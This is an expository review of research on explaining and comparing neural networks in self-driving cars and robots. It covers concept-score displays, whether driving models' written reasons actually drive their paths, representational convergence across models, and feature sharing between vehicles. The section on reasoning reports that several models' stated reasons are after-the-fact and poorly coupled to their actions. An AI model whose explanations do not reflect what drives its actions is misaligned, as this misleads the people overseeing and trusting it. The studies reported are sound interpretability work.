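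In the second, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped at the same place with a similar pattern of scores and speeds. This test, which used the causal design, rules out the cone but doesn't prove that this score caused the stop, since another score, such as the one for "stopped", could also have changed. A more direct test would be to lower only the "approaching stopped vehicle" score and see whether the planner chose a path that kept the car moving.

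In the third, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over 23 tests, the driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist but the planner was not set up to receive that information. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes.

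So the driver was right to be cautious. But the low score alone couldn't show whether the planner hadn't represented the cyclist or the classifier had failed to detect that representation. The case also contradicts Tomov's general claim that "If the car brakes, it’s because a given concept triggered it". CW-Net explains the planner's choice of path, which other systems in the car can override.

### Does the display help people?

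To find out whether other people would draw the same conclusions, Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three situations to 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 laypeople. Both before and after seeing the concept scores, participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the scene changed.

With the scores, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 lay participants did better at choosing the reason. Switching to the correct reason counted as an improvement, as did becoming more confident in it or less confident in the wrong one. People who improved on this task also tended to make better predictions. There was no control group, so seeing the same video a second time may have helped too.

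A larger study, this one with a control group, used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where the safety driver drove by hand for several hours while CW-Net ran in the background. After each of 12 clips, participants answered questions about what the system had detected (perception), why the car had acted as it did (comprehension) and what it would do if something changed (projection). Of the 99 participants whose answers counted, 51 saw the concept scores and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

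| Question | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The gains for surprising clips were statistically significant, but none of the differences for unsurprising clips were after a correction for the number of comparisons. Still, comprehension fell for unsurprising clips by nearly as much as projection rose for surprising ones, and this drop would have been significant at the usual 5% level without the correction. Concept scores may therefore confuse people when the car is behaving normally.

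The study tests how well people read the display, but not whether the display gives the real cause of the car's behaviour. A human, not the planner, was driving in every clip. The researchers picked moments when the driver happened to behave as the planner had on the track, for example by stopping beside parked vehicles.

Participants also did not control a car. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project's website says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them.

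### What a concept score can hide

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the final decision depends only on the concept scores. This is true of the causal design, and an ordinary probe doesn't guarantee it. Even so, a concept score may not measure what its name suggests.

A score can take many values, so it can carry information unrelated to its label, which researchers call leakage. In the paper's formulas, R′ receives the raw scores, before a further function turns them into percentages. Raw scores of −6 and −9 for "close to cyclist" would both appear as less than 1% on the display, but R′ could treat them differently. For example, C could use the difference between them to encode the width of the lane. Training encourages leakage because L_trajectory falls whenever the extra information helps CW-Net copy the original planner.

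CW-Net seems able to drive only because its scores differ between paths in ways that the labels don't describe. The labels describe the whole scenario, such as a car turning left at an intersection, and the paper's description suggests that all 146 paths in a scenario share them. If so, a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would give every path the same scores, and R′ would have no basis for choosing between them.

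The classifier is also often wrong. On new scenes, its average accuracy was 54% and its average precision 23%, so for a typical concept, most of the scenes it flagged did not contain it. Its F1 score was 0.82 for "slow" but close to zero for "close to cyclist". Driving performance still hardly changed, which would be surprising if R′ relied only on what the concept names describe.

Kenny and colleagues argue that poorly recognised concepts can be useful because they may reveal what the planner has failed to learn, as with the cyclist. Engineers therefore have good reason to investigate a low score, but this does little to help a passenger trust a high one. One way to measure leakage would be to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches R′ and see how much worse the car drives.

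The display is also limited to a fixed list of concepts. The model in the first two track tests had no concept for a traffic cone or a pickup zone, so the display could not have confirmed either of the driver's guesses. If a cone had caused the stop, it would have done so through the score for some other concept. Only removing the cone could show whether it was the cause. Kenny and colleagues suggest extending the list, perhaps with concepts that the network learns without labels.

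### Reasons in sentences

A network that writes sentences has no fixed list of concepts, so it could mention the cone. In 2023 Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model that commented on driving, and in 2024 it introduced LINGO-2, which also drove. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence before they produce a path, for example that the car will nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane.

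But the sentence may not determine the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some driving networks produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. The text may then explain the action only after the fact. Even when the path does depend on the text, the network usually also has access to the camera images, so it can bypass the text, which CW-Net's causal design prevents.

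*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that understand causes better also plan better. It asks 13 models, 10 of them built for driving, 7,285 questions about which objects affect a car's behaviour. An object counts as a cause if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. For example, a green light may be a cause, while a parked van at the roadside is not.

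Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the error of the planned path (−0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 had the fourth most accurate paths but answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing. The general-purpose model it is based on scored 70.6%. The sample of models is small, and the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. A model could also give the right reason for its own path and still do badly on a general test.

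### Changing the reasons

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They describe an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. Because that study compared different models, it couldn't show whether any one of them used its own text.

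Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed and replaced the text that the model had written. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision it stated. They made this last change in three ways, by having a language model rewrite the decision, by negating it with a template, or by inserting one from another scene. Any change of wording might affect the path, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

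Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the original. The table gives Δ in metres. For comparison, the last column gives the change in the path, without any subtraction, when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and test set | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
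| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text in the usual place than on what the text meant. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of decision. It has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 but had further training with reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference.

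Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving, because even the most influential edit to Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning had only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and the same edit moved the end of the car's path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could put a car in the wrong lane. A small effect can also be desirable, because a car shouldn't drive into a pedestrian when its text wrongly describes the road as clear.

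Chembu and colleagues found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tested only one scene. The larger study suggests that this scene was not typical.

### When the text and the path disagree

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the path. They selected scenes in which the text announced a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

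| Model and test set | Path matched the text | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. In Alpamayo-1.5, the typical endpoints of "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM. However, the measure may misjudge small movements, because a car that nudges right within its lane on a road that bends left can still end up to the left of where it started. When the researchers edited the images to remove an object mentioned in the text, the models also revised the text, but the new path didn't always follow it.

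AutoVLA's text predicts the direction of its path well, but changing the decision stated in the text has little effect on the path. This is probably because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which can shape both the text and the path. A passenger could therefore use the text to anticipate a turn, but not to learn what caused it. Editing Alpamayo-1.5's text does change its path, but the direction stated in the text is a poor guide to where the path ends.

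## Do models in different bodies come to represent the world alike?

When driving networks write out their reasons, we can compare those sentences directly, but we can't compare the networks' activations number by number because each network learns its own coordinates during training. Even two copies of one design usually have different activations for the same scene if they start from different random weights.

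Suppose three robots have each learned codes for a cup, a table and a new object.

| Object | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Table | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| New object | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

Robot B's space is robot A's rotated by 90 degrees, so both robots arrange the three objects identically. In each space, the new object has a similarity of 0.6 to the cup and 0.8 to the table. Comparing the two robots' codes for the new object directly would miss this match, because their dot product is 0. Robot C's numbers look more like A's, but C places the new object closer to the cup than to the table.

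Researchers study two ways that robots could come to share a representation of the world. Networks trained separately might converge on the same one, or a single network trained on data from many robots might learn one that serves them all. A shared representation found after joint training is only weak evidence that separately trained networks would converge, because pooling the data already pushes the network towards a common representation.

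### Measures of alignment

Relative representations, which Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace a code's coordinates with its similarities to a set of reference inputs, or anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₙ))

With the cup and the table as anchors, the new object becomes (0.6, 0.8) for both A and B, and (0.8, 0.6) for C. The method cancels rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. If B's space were also stretched in one direction, its similarities would no longer match A's.

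Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives one score for two whole sets of codes. *VLA-Trace* (2026) gives the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input, one column per activation, and each column's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A and B score 1. The new object resembles different things in A and C, but they still score 0.95 because the large difference between cup and table dominates the calculation.

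Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which inputs lie close together:

m-kNN(A, B) = (1/N) Σ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

Here Nₖᴬ(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in A's space, and N is the number of inputs. With k = 1, A and B score 1. A and C agree on the nearest neighbours of the cup and the table but not of the new object, so they score 2/3.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations, rather than comparing their geometry. Researchers run the early layers of network A, pass the result through a small trained adapter, and continue with the later layers of network B. If the combined network still does its task, B's later layers can use what A's early layers computed. When B's representation is the same as A's but rotated by 90 degrees, the adapter only has to turn (x, y) into (−y, x). As with probes, though, a powerful adapter may do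 some of the computation itself.

All four methods need matched inputs, but robots with different cameras and arms rarely record the same moment. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that aligning two spaces without matched inputs depends on whether the points in each space can be identified from that space alone. In the example they can, because the three similarities (0, 0.6 and 0.8) all differ. If the new object were equally similar to the cup and the table, we couldn't tell from the geometry which of the two was the cup.

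### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that separately trained networks are converging. It reports that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly place the same items close together, even though one kind receives pictures and the other text. The paper suggests that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and names the idea after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances.

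They propose several pressures in this direction. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, since most would fail at one task or another. Larger networks are more likely to find a good representation if one exists, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which observations occur together. Under idealised conditions, the similarity of two codes approaches, up to a constant,

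K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If cups appear in 25% of kitchen scenes, tables in 40% and both in 20%, K is log(0.20/(0.25 × 0.40)), or about 0.69. This value depends on the kitchens, not the camera, so two robots with different cameras should arrive at the same value.

But it also depends on which scenes a robot encounters, which its body affects. A warehouse robot with a suction gripper may never see a cup on a table. Robots also change their surroundings by acting, so two robots in the same kitchen can collect different data. The argument therefore predicts convergence most clearly for networks that learn from similar experience. It also does not show whether the shared arrangement would match human concepts.

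### What later tests found

Some of the reported similarity comes from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their average CKA was 0.612 after training but 0.864 with random weights, so training had made them less alike. A high CKA, like a probe's result, therefore needs to be compared with the result from untrained networks.

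Network size can also inflate similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same two networks get when their inputs are randomly mismatched. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

Language and vision models agree less closely than it first seemed. Huh and colleagues had tested networks on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, measuring how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours two networks shared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the test to a million pairs and found a weaker link between a language model's performance and its alignment with vision models. The nearest neighbours of a cup may be any kitchen scenes among 1,024 pictures but are probably other cups among a million,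 so two networks have to agree on much finer distinctions in the larger set.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested whether 204 pairs of models also agree on how similar two inputs are. Alignment fell substantially as the test required closer agreement, and the advantage of larger vision models faded. On a measure of global structure, however, 196 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict when their similarities had to match within 0.001, and 123 did at 0.0001. In the example, separately trained networks may agree that the new object is closer to the table than to the cup without agreeing that the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6. This would limit how well relative representations could transfer a code from one machine to another.

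A more basic objection is that similar geometry need not mean similar content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for genuine representation. Two networks might both place cups near tables even though one responds to cups and the other to the kitchens around them. Researchers could tell these networks apart by testing them on cups in unusual places, which shows how much an alignment score depends on the test inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that explaining alignment probably requires considering the data used to compare models, as well as the models and their capacity. It adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

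Some experimental evidence supports the idea that training on many tasks narrows the range of representations that networks learn. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained small transformers on seven tasks, including computing distances and triangle areas. Networks trained on one task differed substantially from each other, even when only their random starting points differed. Those trained on two tasks developed more regular and more similar representations. This suggests that household robots with many duties would be more likely to converge than machines built for one, although toy transformers are very different from both.

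### World models with different encoders

Few studies have tested the hypothesis directly on networks that control machines or predict the effects of actions. Li, Ma and colleagues did so in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), using versions of DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the next output of a frozen image encoder. Each version had a different encoder. DINOv2 had learned from unlabelled photographs, SigLIP from captioned images, and MAE by filling in missing parts of pictures. These three are transformers, while a fourth, ResNet, has an older convolutional design. Each version learned the same five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and moving a rope.

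The researchers used nearest-neighbour overlap to measure how similar each predictor was to the one built on the smallest DINOv2 encoder. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to this reference predictor in most tasks, but the one built on ResNet remained very different from it. Poor performance can't fully explain the difference. In the maze, the ResNet version succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 versions (72% to 74%), yet it was less similar to the reference than they were.

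The similarity could have come from the encoders, which already agreed to some extent. To check this, Li and colleagues measured the overlap between models before and after prediction training. The overlap was usually lower in the predictors after one round of training than in the encoders, but it had often risen again by round ten. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders over that period, so the later rise seems to come from learning to predict. With longer training, the overlap rose, fell or levelled off, depending on the model and task.

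Li and colleagues then stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. The table shows how often the combined predictor completed two navigation tasks.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (original) | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP | SigLIP (original) | 100% | 86% |
| MAE | MAE (original) | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
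| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The stitched models kept much of the original models' ability in the maze. They lost more in the Wall task, where the agent has to get past a wall, and those that used MAE's early layers failed almost completely. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE being a weaker planner. But MAE's early layers give its own later layers enough information to succeed 56% of the time, so the adapter evidently failed to make that information usable for the other models.

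The paper's summary score also makes stitching look better than it is. It divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two original rates, which gives SigLIP and MAE 0.50 / (0.86 × 0.56) = 1.04 on Wall. That looks like perfect retention, although the stitched model did worse than both originals. Stitching in layers from an untrained predictor would show how much of the stitched model's success comes from the adapters.

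All versions had the same predictor design, data, tasks and simulated bodies, and differed only in how they processed images. This is the main limit on what the comparison can show about models in different bodies.

### Robot policies and driving networks

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compared the representations of a network trained to act with those of networks that were not. A simulated agent learned to follow written instructions in BabyAI, a simple grid world, by imitating demonstrations. Between 70% and 73% of the 15 nearest neighbours in its representations matched those in language models and in BLIP, a vision-language model, which is close to the agreement among the language models. But the wording of the instructions may explain part of this match, since two commands about a red ball share words as well as a goal.

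Alignment measures can also compare representations within one policy. *VLA-Trace* uses CKA to track how robot training changes a VLA, and to compare how the VLA represents images and text. Neither comparison shows whether two VLAs trained on different robots represent the world alike.

Probing the same quantity in several networks doesn't show whether they represent the world alike either. Jeon and colleagues read predictions about nearby vehicles from three driving networks, but each network needs its own probe, so all three probes could succeed even if the networks arranged traffic scenes quite differently. A direct test would feed the same recorded scenes to all three networks and compare which scenes are nearest neighbours in each.

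### One network for many robots

Robotics companies usually work on joint training, because each type of robot has little data of its own. The Open X-Embodiment collection, released in 2023, was a milestone. It contains about a million recordings from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions, according to Live in the Future. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) cites this work as evidence that varied robot data helps. It adds that few systems had shown a robot doing a task that appeared only in another robot's training data.

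Their own model controls three robots with one set of weights: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and the humanoid Apollo. They trained it with a new architecture and recipe called Motion Transfer, then tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Models trained on a single robot did poorly, and the full system did significantly better.

Motion Transfer helped some robots more than others. ALOHA already had a large dataset, and adding other robots' data helped it little without Motion Transfer. Apollo had the least data and gained the most from other robots' data, but Motion Transfer itself made less difference there. The team suggests that Motion Transfer's "alignment capabilities" may be weaker when bodies differ more. However, they inferred the alignment from performance in these tests. Comparing the model's activations for two robots doing the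 same task would test this explanation.

The same caution applies to π0.7, which Physical Intelligence (2026) says in *π0.7* can transfer to new robots without further training. The Decoder reports that a two-armed UR5e folded T-shirts with 80% success, although Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data on that robot. Google DeepMind similarly says in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* that its model adapts to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. A network could transfer a skill such as folding by learning what a folded shirt looks like from one robot and how to move from another, without representing a fold the same way for both.

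### Learning from human hands

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They treated people as another kind of robot. Volunteers wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they did household tasks, and software tracked their hands. The researchers fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on 14 hours of these recordings, mixed with robot demonstrations of related tasks. In each test, only the human recordings covered the new element, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or the rule for sorting eggs by colour.

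| Test | Measure | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying spices in a new kitchen | Success | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new bedroom | Success | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | Task score | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | Sorting accuracy | 57% | 78% |

The benefit of human data depended on the VLA's pretraining. Human data did not help when the VLA had no robot pretraining, or when its pretraining covered only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. It helped considerably when pretraining covered three quarters or more of that variety, and most when pretraining also included many other types of robot.

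To find out why, Kareer and colleagues averaged the network's output codes for each human or robot observation and plotted them with t-SNE, a two-dimensional mapping method that tends to keep neighbouring points together. Without pretraining, human and robot points formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more varied, which the researchers interpret as a sign that a representation independent of the body was emerging.

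The plots are direct evidence about the network, but they don't provide an alignment score. The human and robot groups can overlap even if a clip of a person holding an egg lies next to one of a robot holding a spice jar. A stricter test would check whether each human clip's nearest robot clip shows the same action. The researchers had also converted hand movements into roughly the same format as gripper movements, which made it easier for the network to represent them alike. And varied pretraining could improve transfer and increase the overlap without either effect causing the other.

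### Latent action models

Converting movements by hand becomes difficult when bodies have little in common. A command for one robot may list seven joint angles, while one for another sets the positions of sixteen finger joints. A latent action model instead learns a code for what an action changes in the image. It has two parts:

zₜ = IDM(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = FDM(xₜ, zₜ)

An inverse dynamics model compares the codes of two successive images and produces a latent action, z. A forward dynamics model uses z to predict the second image from the first. If a hand and a gripper both push a cup to the right, the same z could describe both movements. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) lists several vision-language-action models that use latent actions to connect different bodies, including UniVLA, villa-X and GR00T N1.

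Because the IDM receives the second image, it can copy that image into z, which makes prediction easy without capturing the action. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by altering the images differently for the IDM and the FDM, so that a copied image would no longer match the FDM's. They also trained a decoder to recover the recorded movement from z.

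Huang and colleagues trained a world model on data from people, a two-armed humanoid and a single Franka arm. When they mapped 7,000 latent actions in two dimensions, the three sources overlapped. The sources stayed separate in a comparison model that encoded the recorded movements directly, even when all three shared one encoder. Without the movement decoder, latent actions from people and the humanoid overlapped, but those from the Franka arm did not. This is probably because the camera was on the head for people and the humanoid but stood beside the Franka arm.

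Huang and colleagues also tested whether a code keeps its meaning in another body. They took latent actions from a video of the humanoid and gave them to the FDM with an image of a human hand. In the example they show, the predicted hand moved right and up, as the robot's hand had. With the comparison model's codes, the hands barely moved. This test is closer to an intervention than a map of points is, but the paper presents examples rather than an error measured over many videos. The researchers note that the code describes the direction of movement in the image, so the same physical movement may get a different code when filmed from another angle.

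They then adapted both models to a simulated robot with multi-fingered hands and used each world model to choose among actions proposed by a VLA. The robot picked up an object and put it down again in 22% of attempts with the latent-action model and 15% with the comparison model, which is the 46.7% relative improvement reported in the abstract. Averaging the VLA's proposals without any world model gave 17%. On five new variants of LIBERO tasks, the success rate was 92.0% with the latent-action model and 82.4% with the comparison model. Adding more bodies to the pretraining data improved results with latent actions but worsened them with directly encoded movements, which fits the idea that a common code helps.

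### Do matching actions get matching codes?

Several later studies use retrieval to measure how well actions correspond across bodies, which overlapping maps don't show. *SALA* (2026) takes a clip from one body and looks for the robot clip with the most similar latent action. In a simulator where both bodies shared the same viewpoint and workspace, a model trained on reconstruction alone retrieved a clip of the same basic action 41.3% of the time. Adding a training loss that pulls matching actions together raised this to 78.2%.

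On real videos of people and robots, the network trained with reconstruction alone retrieved the same task 3.8% of the time, close to chance. Adding the additional loss raised this to 34.2%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because this loss increases the same similarity that the retrieval test uses. But the matches were about as close in meaning for tasks missing from the robot data as for tasks in it, which suggests that the network did more than memorize pairs.

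*HARP-VLA* (2026) also found that latent actions from people and robots often matched poorly without explicit alignment. Systems that add this alignment are trained to produce it, so it isn't evidence that representations from different bodies converge by themselves. The same is true of *Latent Action Diffusion for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation* (2025), where the training loss pulls together the codes for corresponding poses of a human hand and different robot hands.

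Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee a useful code for actions. *UMI-Bridge* (2026) compared models trained on video of people and on recordings from a hand-held gripper. The model trained only to predict scored best at prediction, 0.589 against 0.476 for the full model. But when researchers decoded wrist movements from its latent actions, the errors were about three times as large as the full model's. So even if world models converge because they all predict the same surroundings, as Li and colleagues propose, their codes for actions may still differ.

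Some layers may also align more easily than others. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) observes that robots can often reuse each other's plans and the meaning of a task, but need several more steps to turn these into movement. A robot with fingers and one with a suction gripper can both use the plan "put the cup on the shelf", but the fingers need a rim or a handle to grip and the suction gripper needs a smooth surface. The layers closest to movement may well represent the cup differently as a result.

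## Can vehicles and robots exchange their internal representations?

Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind the stopped van, hidden from the approaching car. A second car coming the other way can detect her and could warn the first by radio. Engineers call this kind of sharing between vehicles, robots or roadside sensors cooperative or collaborative perception. The second car could send the pedestrian's coordinates or part of its latent representation, which contains much more information. The first car can use that representation only if its own network can interpret it, and separately trained networks arrange the same scenes in ways that only partly match.

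### Three things a car can send

A car can send its raw sensor data, the features its network computes from that data, or its finished detections, usually a box around each road user. *STAMP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these options early, intermediate and late fusion. The table compares how much data each option sends, using illustrative figures rather than measurements from a real car.

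| What the car sends | One frame | At 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| One uncompressed camera image, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels | 6.2 MB | 498 Mbit/s |
| A feature map of 100 by 100 cells, with 64 channels of 4 bytes | 2.56 MB | 205 Mbit/s |
| 50 boxes of 8 numbers, with 4 bytes each | 1.6 kB | 0.13 Mbit/s |

The boxes are 1,600 times smaller than the feature map, but they leave out anything the sender was unsure about. If two cars each see half of a cyclist and are only 40% sure it is one, both might leave it out, even though their combined views could be enough to identify it. Features can preserve such partial evidence, and engineers can compress them. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*, reduced the number of channels 32-fold and still detected objects more accurately than rival methods. The same reduction would shrink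 the map in the table to 80 kB a frame, or 6.4 Mbit/s.

### Fitting another car's map into one's own

Cars that share features usually exchange a bird's-eye-view map, a grid seen from above in which each cell holds a list of activations. V2VNet showed in 2020 how cars could use shared features for both detection and motion prediction. Lu and colleagues describe the process in four steps:

1. Each car's encoder turns its sensor data into a map.
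2. The sender transmits its map, and the system shifts and rotates it into the receiver's coordinates.
3. A fusion network combines the maps cell by cell.
4. A detection head reads the objects from the combined map.

For the second step, suppose the oncoming car is 60 metres ahead of the first car and 3 metres to its left. The oncoming car detects the pedestrian 14 metres ahead and 3 metres to its own left. The cars face opposite ways, so the pedestrian's position relative to the first car is (60, 3) − (14, 3) = (46, 0), straight ahead and just behind the van.

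This calculation requires accurate positions and headings. An error of 2 degrees in the sender's heading misplaces an object 50 metres from the sender by 1.7 metres. Such errors especially harm shared detections. Researchers score detection by average precision, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. AP50 counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover. For a car 1.8 metres wide, a sideways shift of 0.6 metres reduces this ratio to 50%.

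Gao and colleagues added random errors to the positions of four simulated vehicles. When the vehicles shared detections, their detection accuracy (AP50) fell from 0.914 to 0.617, below the 0.874 that one vehicle achieved alone. When they shared features, it fell only from 0.985 to 0.909, probably because a fusion network can learn to tolerate small misalignments.

Much of a map is empty road, so cars can also save bandwidth by choosing which cells to send. Where2comm (2022) chose them using a confidence map that marks the cells likely to matter. Sending only 200 of the 10,000 cells in the example would shrink the message from 2.56 MB to about 51 kB.

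In the third step, the fusion network of Lu and colleagues gives each cell in each map a score, s, for the presence of an object. It then converts the scores into weights:

w₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

If a cell behind the van scores 0 in the first car's map and 2 in the oncoming car's, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the combined cell comes mostly from the oncoming car, which can see the pedestrian. But adding two lists of activations makes sense only if both encode information in the same way, and cars from different makers run different networks.

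### When the networks differ

To test what happens without a common code, Gao and colleagues gave four simulated vehicles different networks and tasks, then let them share features with and without alignment. The table gives AP50 for the detection tasks and the average overlap between predicted and true areas for the mapping tasks.

| Vehicle's sensor and task | Alone | Shared, not aligned | Shared, aligned |
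|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, detecting objects | 0.941 | 0.909 | 0.936 |
| Camera, detecting objects | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.760 |
| Lidar, mapping fixed surroundings | 0.548 | 0.114 | 0.624 |
| Lidar, mapping moving objects | 0.675 | 0.070 | 0.690 |

Sharing unaligned features made both maps almost useless. Alignment helped the camera vehicle most, presumably because its partners had lidar. Even with alignment, sharing made the lidar vehicle that detected objects perform slightly worse than it did alone, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the camera vehicle's inaccuracy.

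One way to align features is to retrain the newcomer's encoder. In HEAL, a method by Lu and colleagues, the first group of cars trains a fusion network and a detection head together, and these parts then stay fixed. A new maker trains only its encoder, on its own recordings, until the fixed parts can detect objects from the encoder's features. In simulation with four types of vehicle, average precision at 70% overlap (AP70) was 0.606 for one vehicle alone, 0.662 with sharing but no alignment, and 0.813 with alignment. Each new type took about three hours to train.

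Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *NegoCollab*, object that a car's other software depends closely on its perception network, which makes the network difficult to replace or retrain. The alternative is to leave the network alone and add an adapter that translates its features. With one adapter for each direction between each pair of models, 10 models need 90 adapters. STAMP reduces this to two per model, or 20, by translating everything through a shared protocol space:

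F_shared = φᵢ(Fᵢ)

F_received = ψⱼ(F_shared)

The sending car's adapter converts its features into the protocol space, and the receiving car's reverter converts them into that car's own code. Feature maps from different cars can also differ in resolution and number of channels, so STAMP uses small convolutional networks for both conversions. Training penalises differences between the translated and target features, and errors in detections made from the translated features. Adding a model took 2.36 hours of training on one graphics card, compared with 17.07 hours for existing methods.

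STAMP takes its protocol space from one network, which may suit some cars poorly. In NegoCollab, an extra network builds the common space from the features of all the founding models. The space is then fixed, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that models joining later lose more information.

### Results on real recordings

Three of these studies also used recordings from real roads. V2V4Real contains drives by two cars, while DAIR-V2X pairs a car with a roadside unit whose lidar has much higher resolution. The table gives AP50 for different networks that share aligned features.

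| Recordings | Method | Who tested it | Alone | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | STAMP | Gao and colleagues | 0.483 | 0.594 |
| V2V4Real | STAMP | Shao and colleagues | 0.504 | 0.466 |
| V2V4Real | NegoCollab | Shao and colleagues | 0.504 | 0.605 |
| DAIR-V2X | STAMP | Shao and colleagues | 0.329 | 0.299 |
| DAIR-V2X | NegoCollab | Shao and colleagues | 0.329 | 0.397 |
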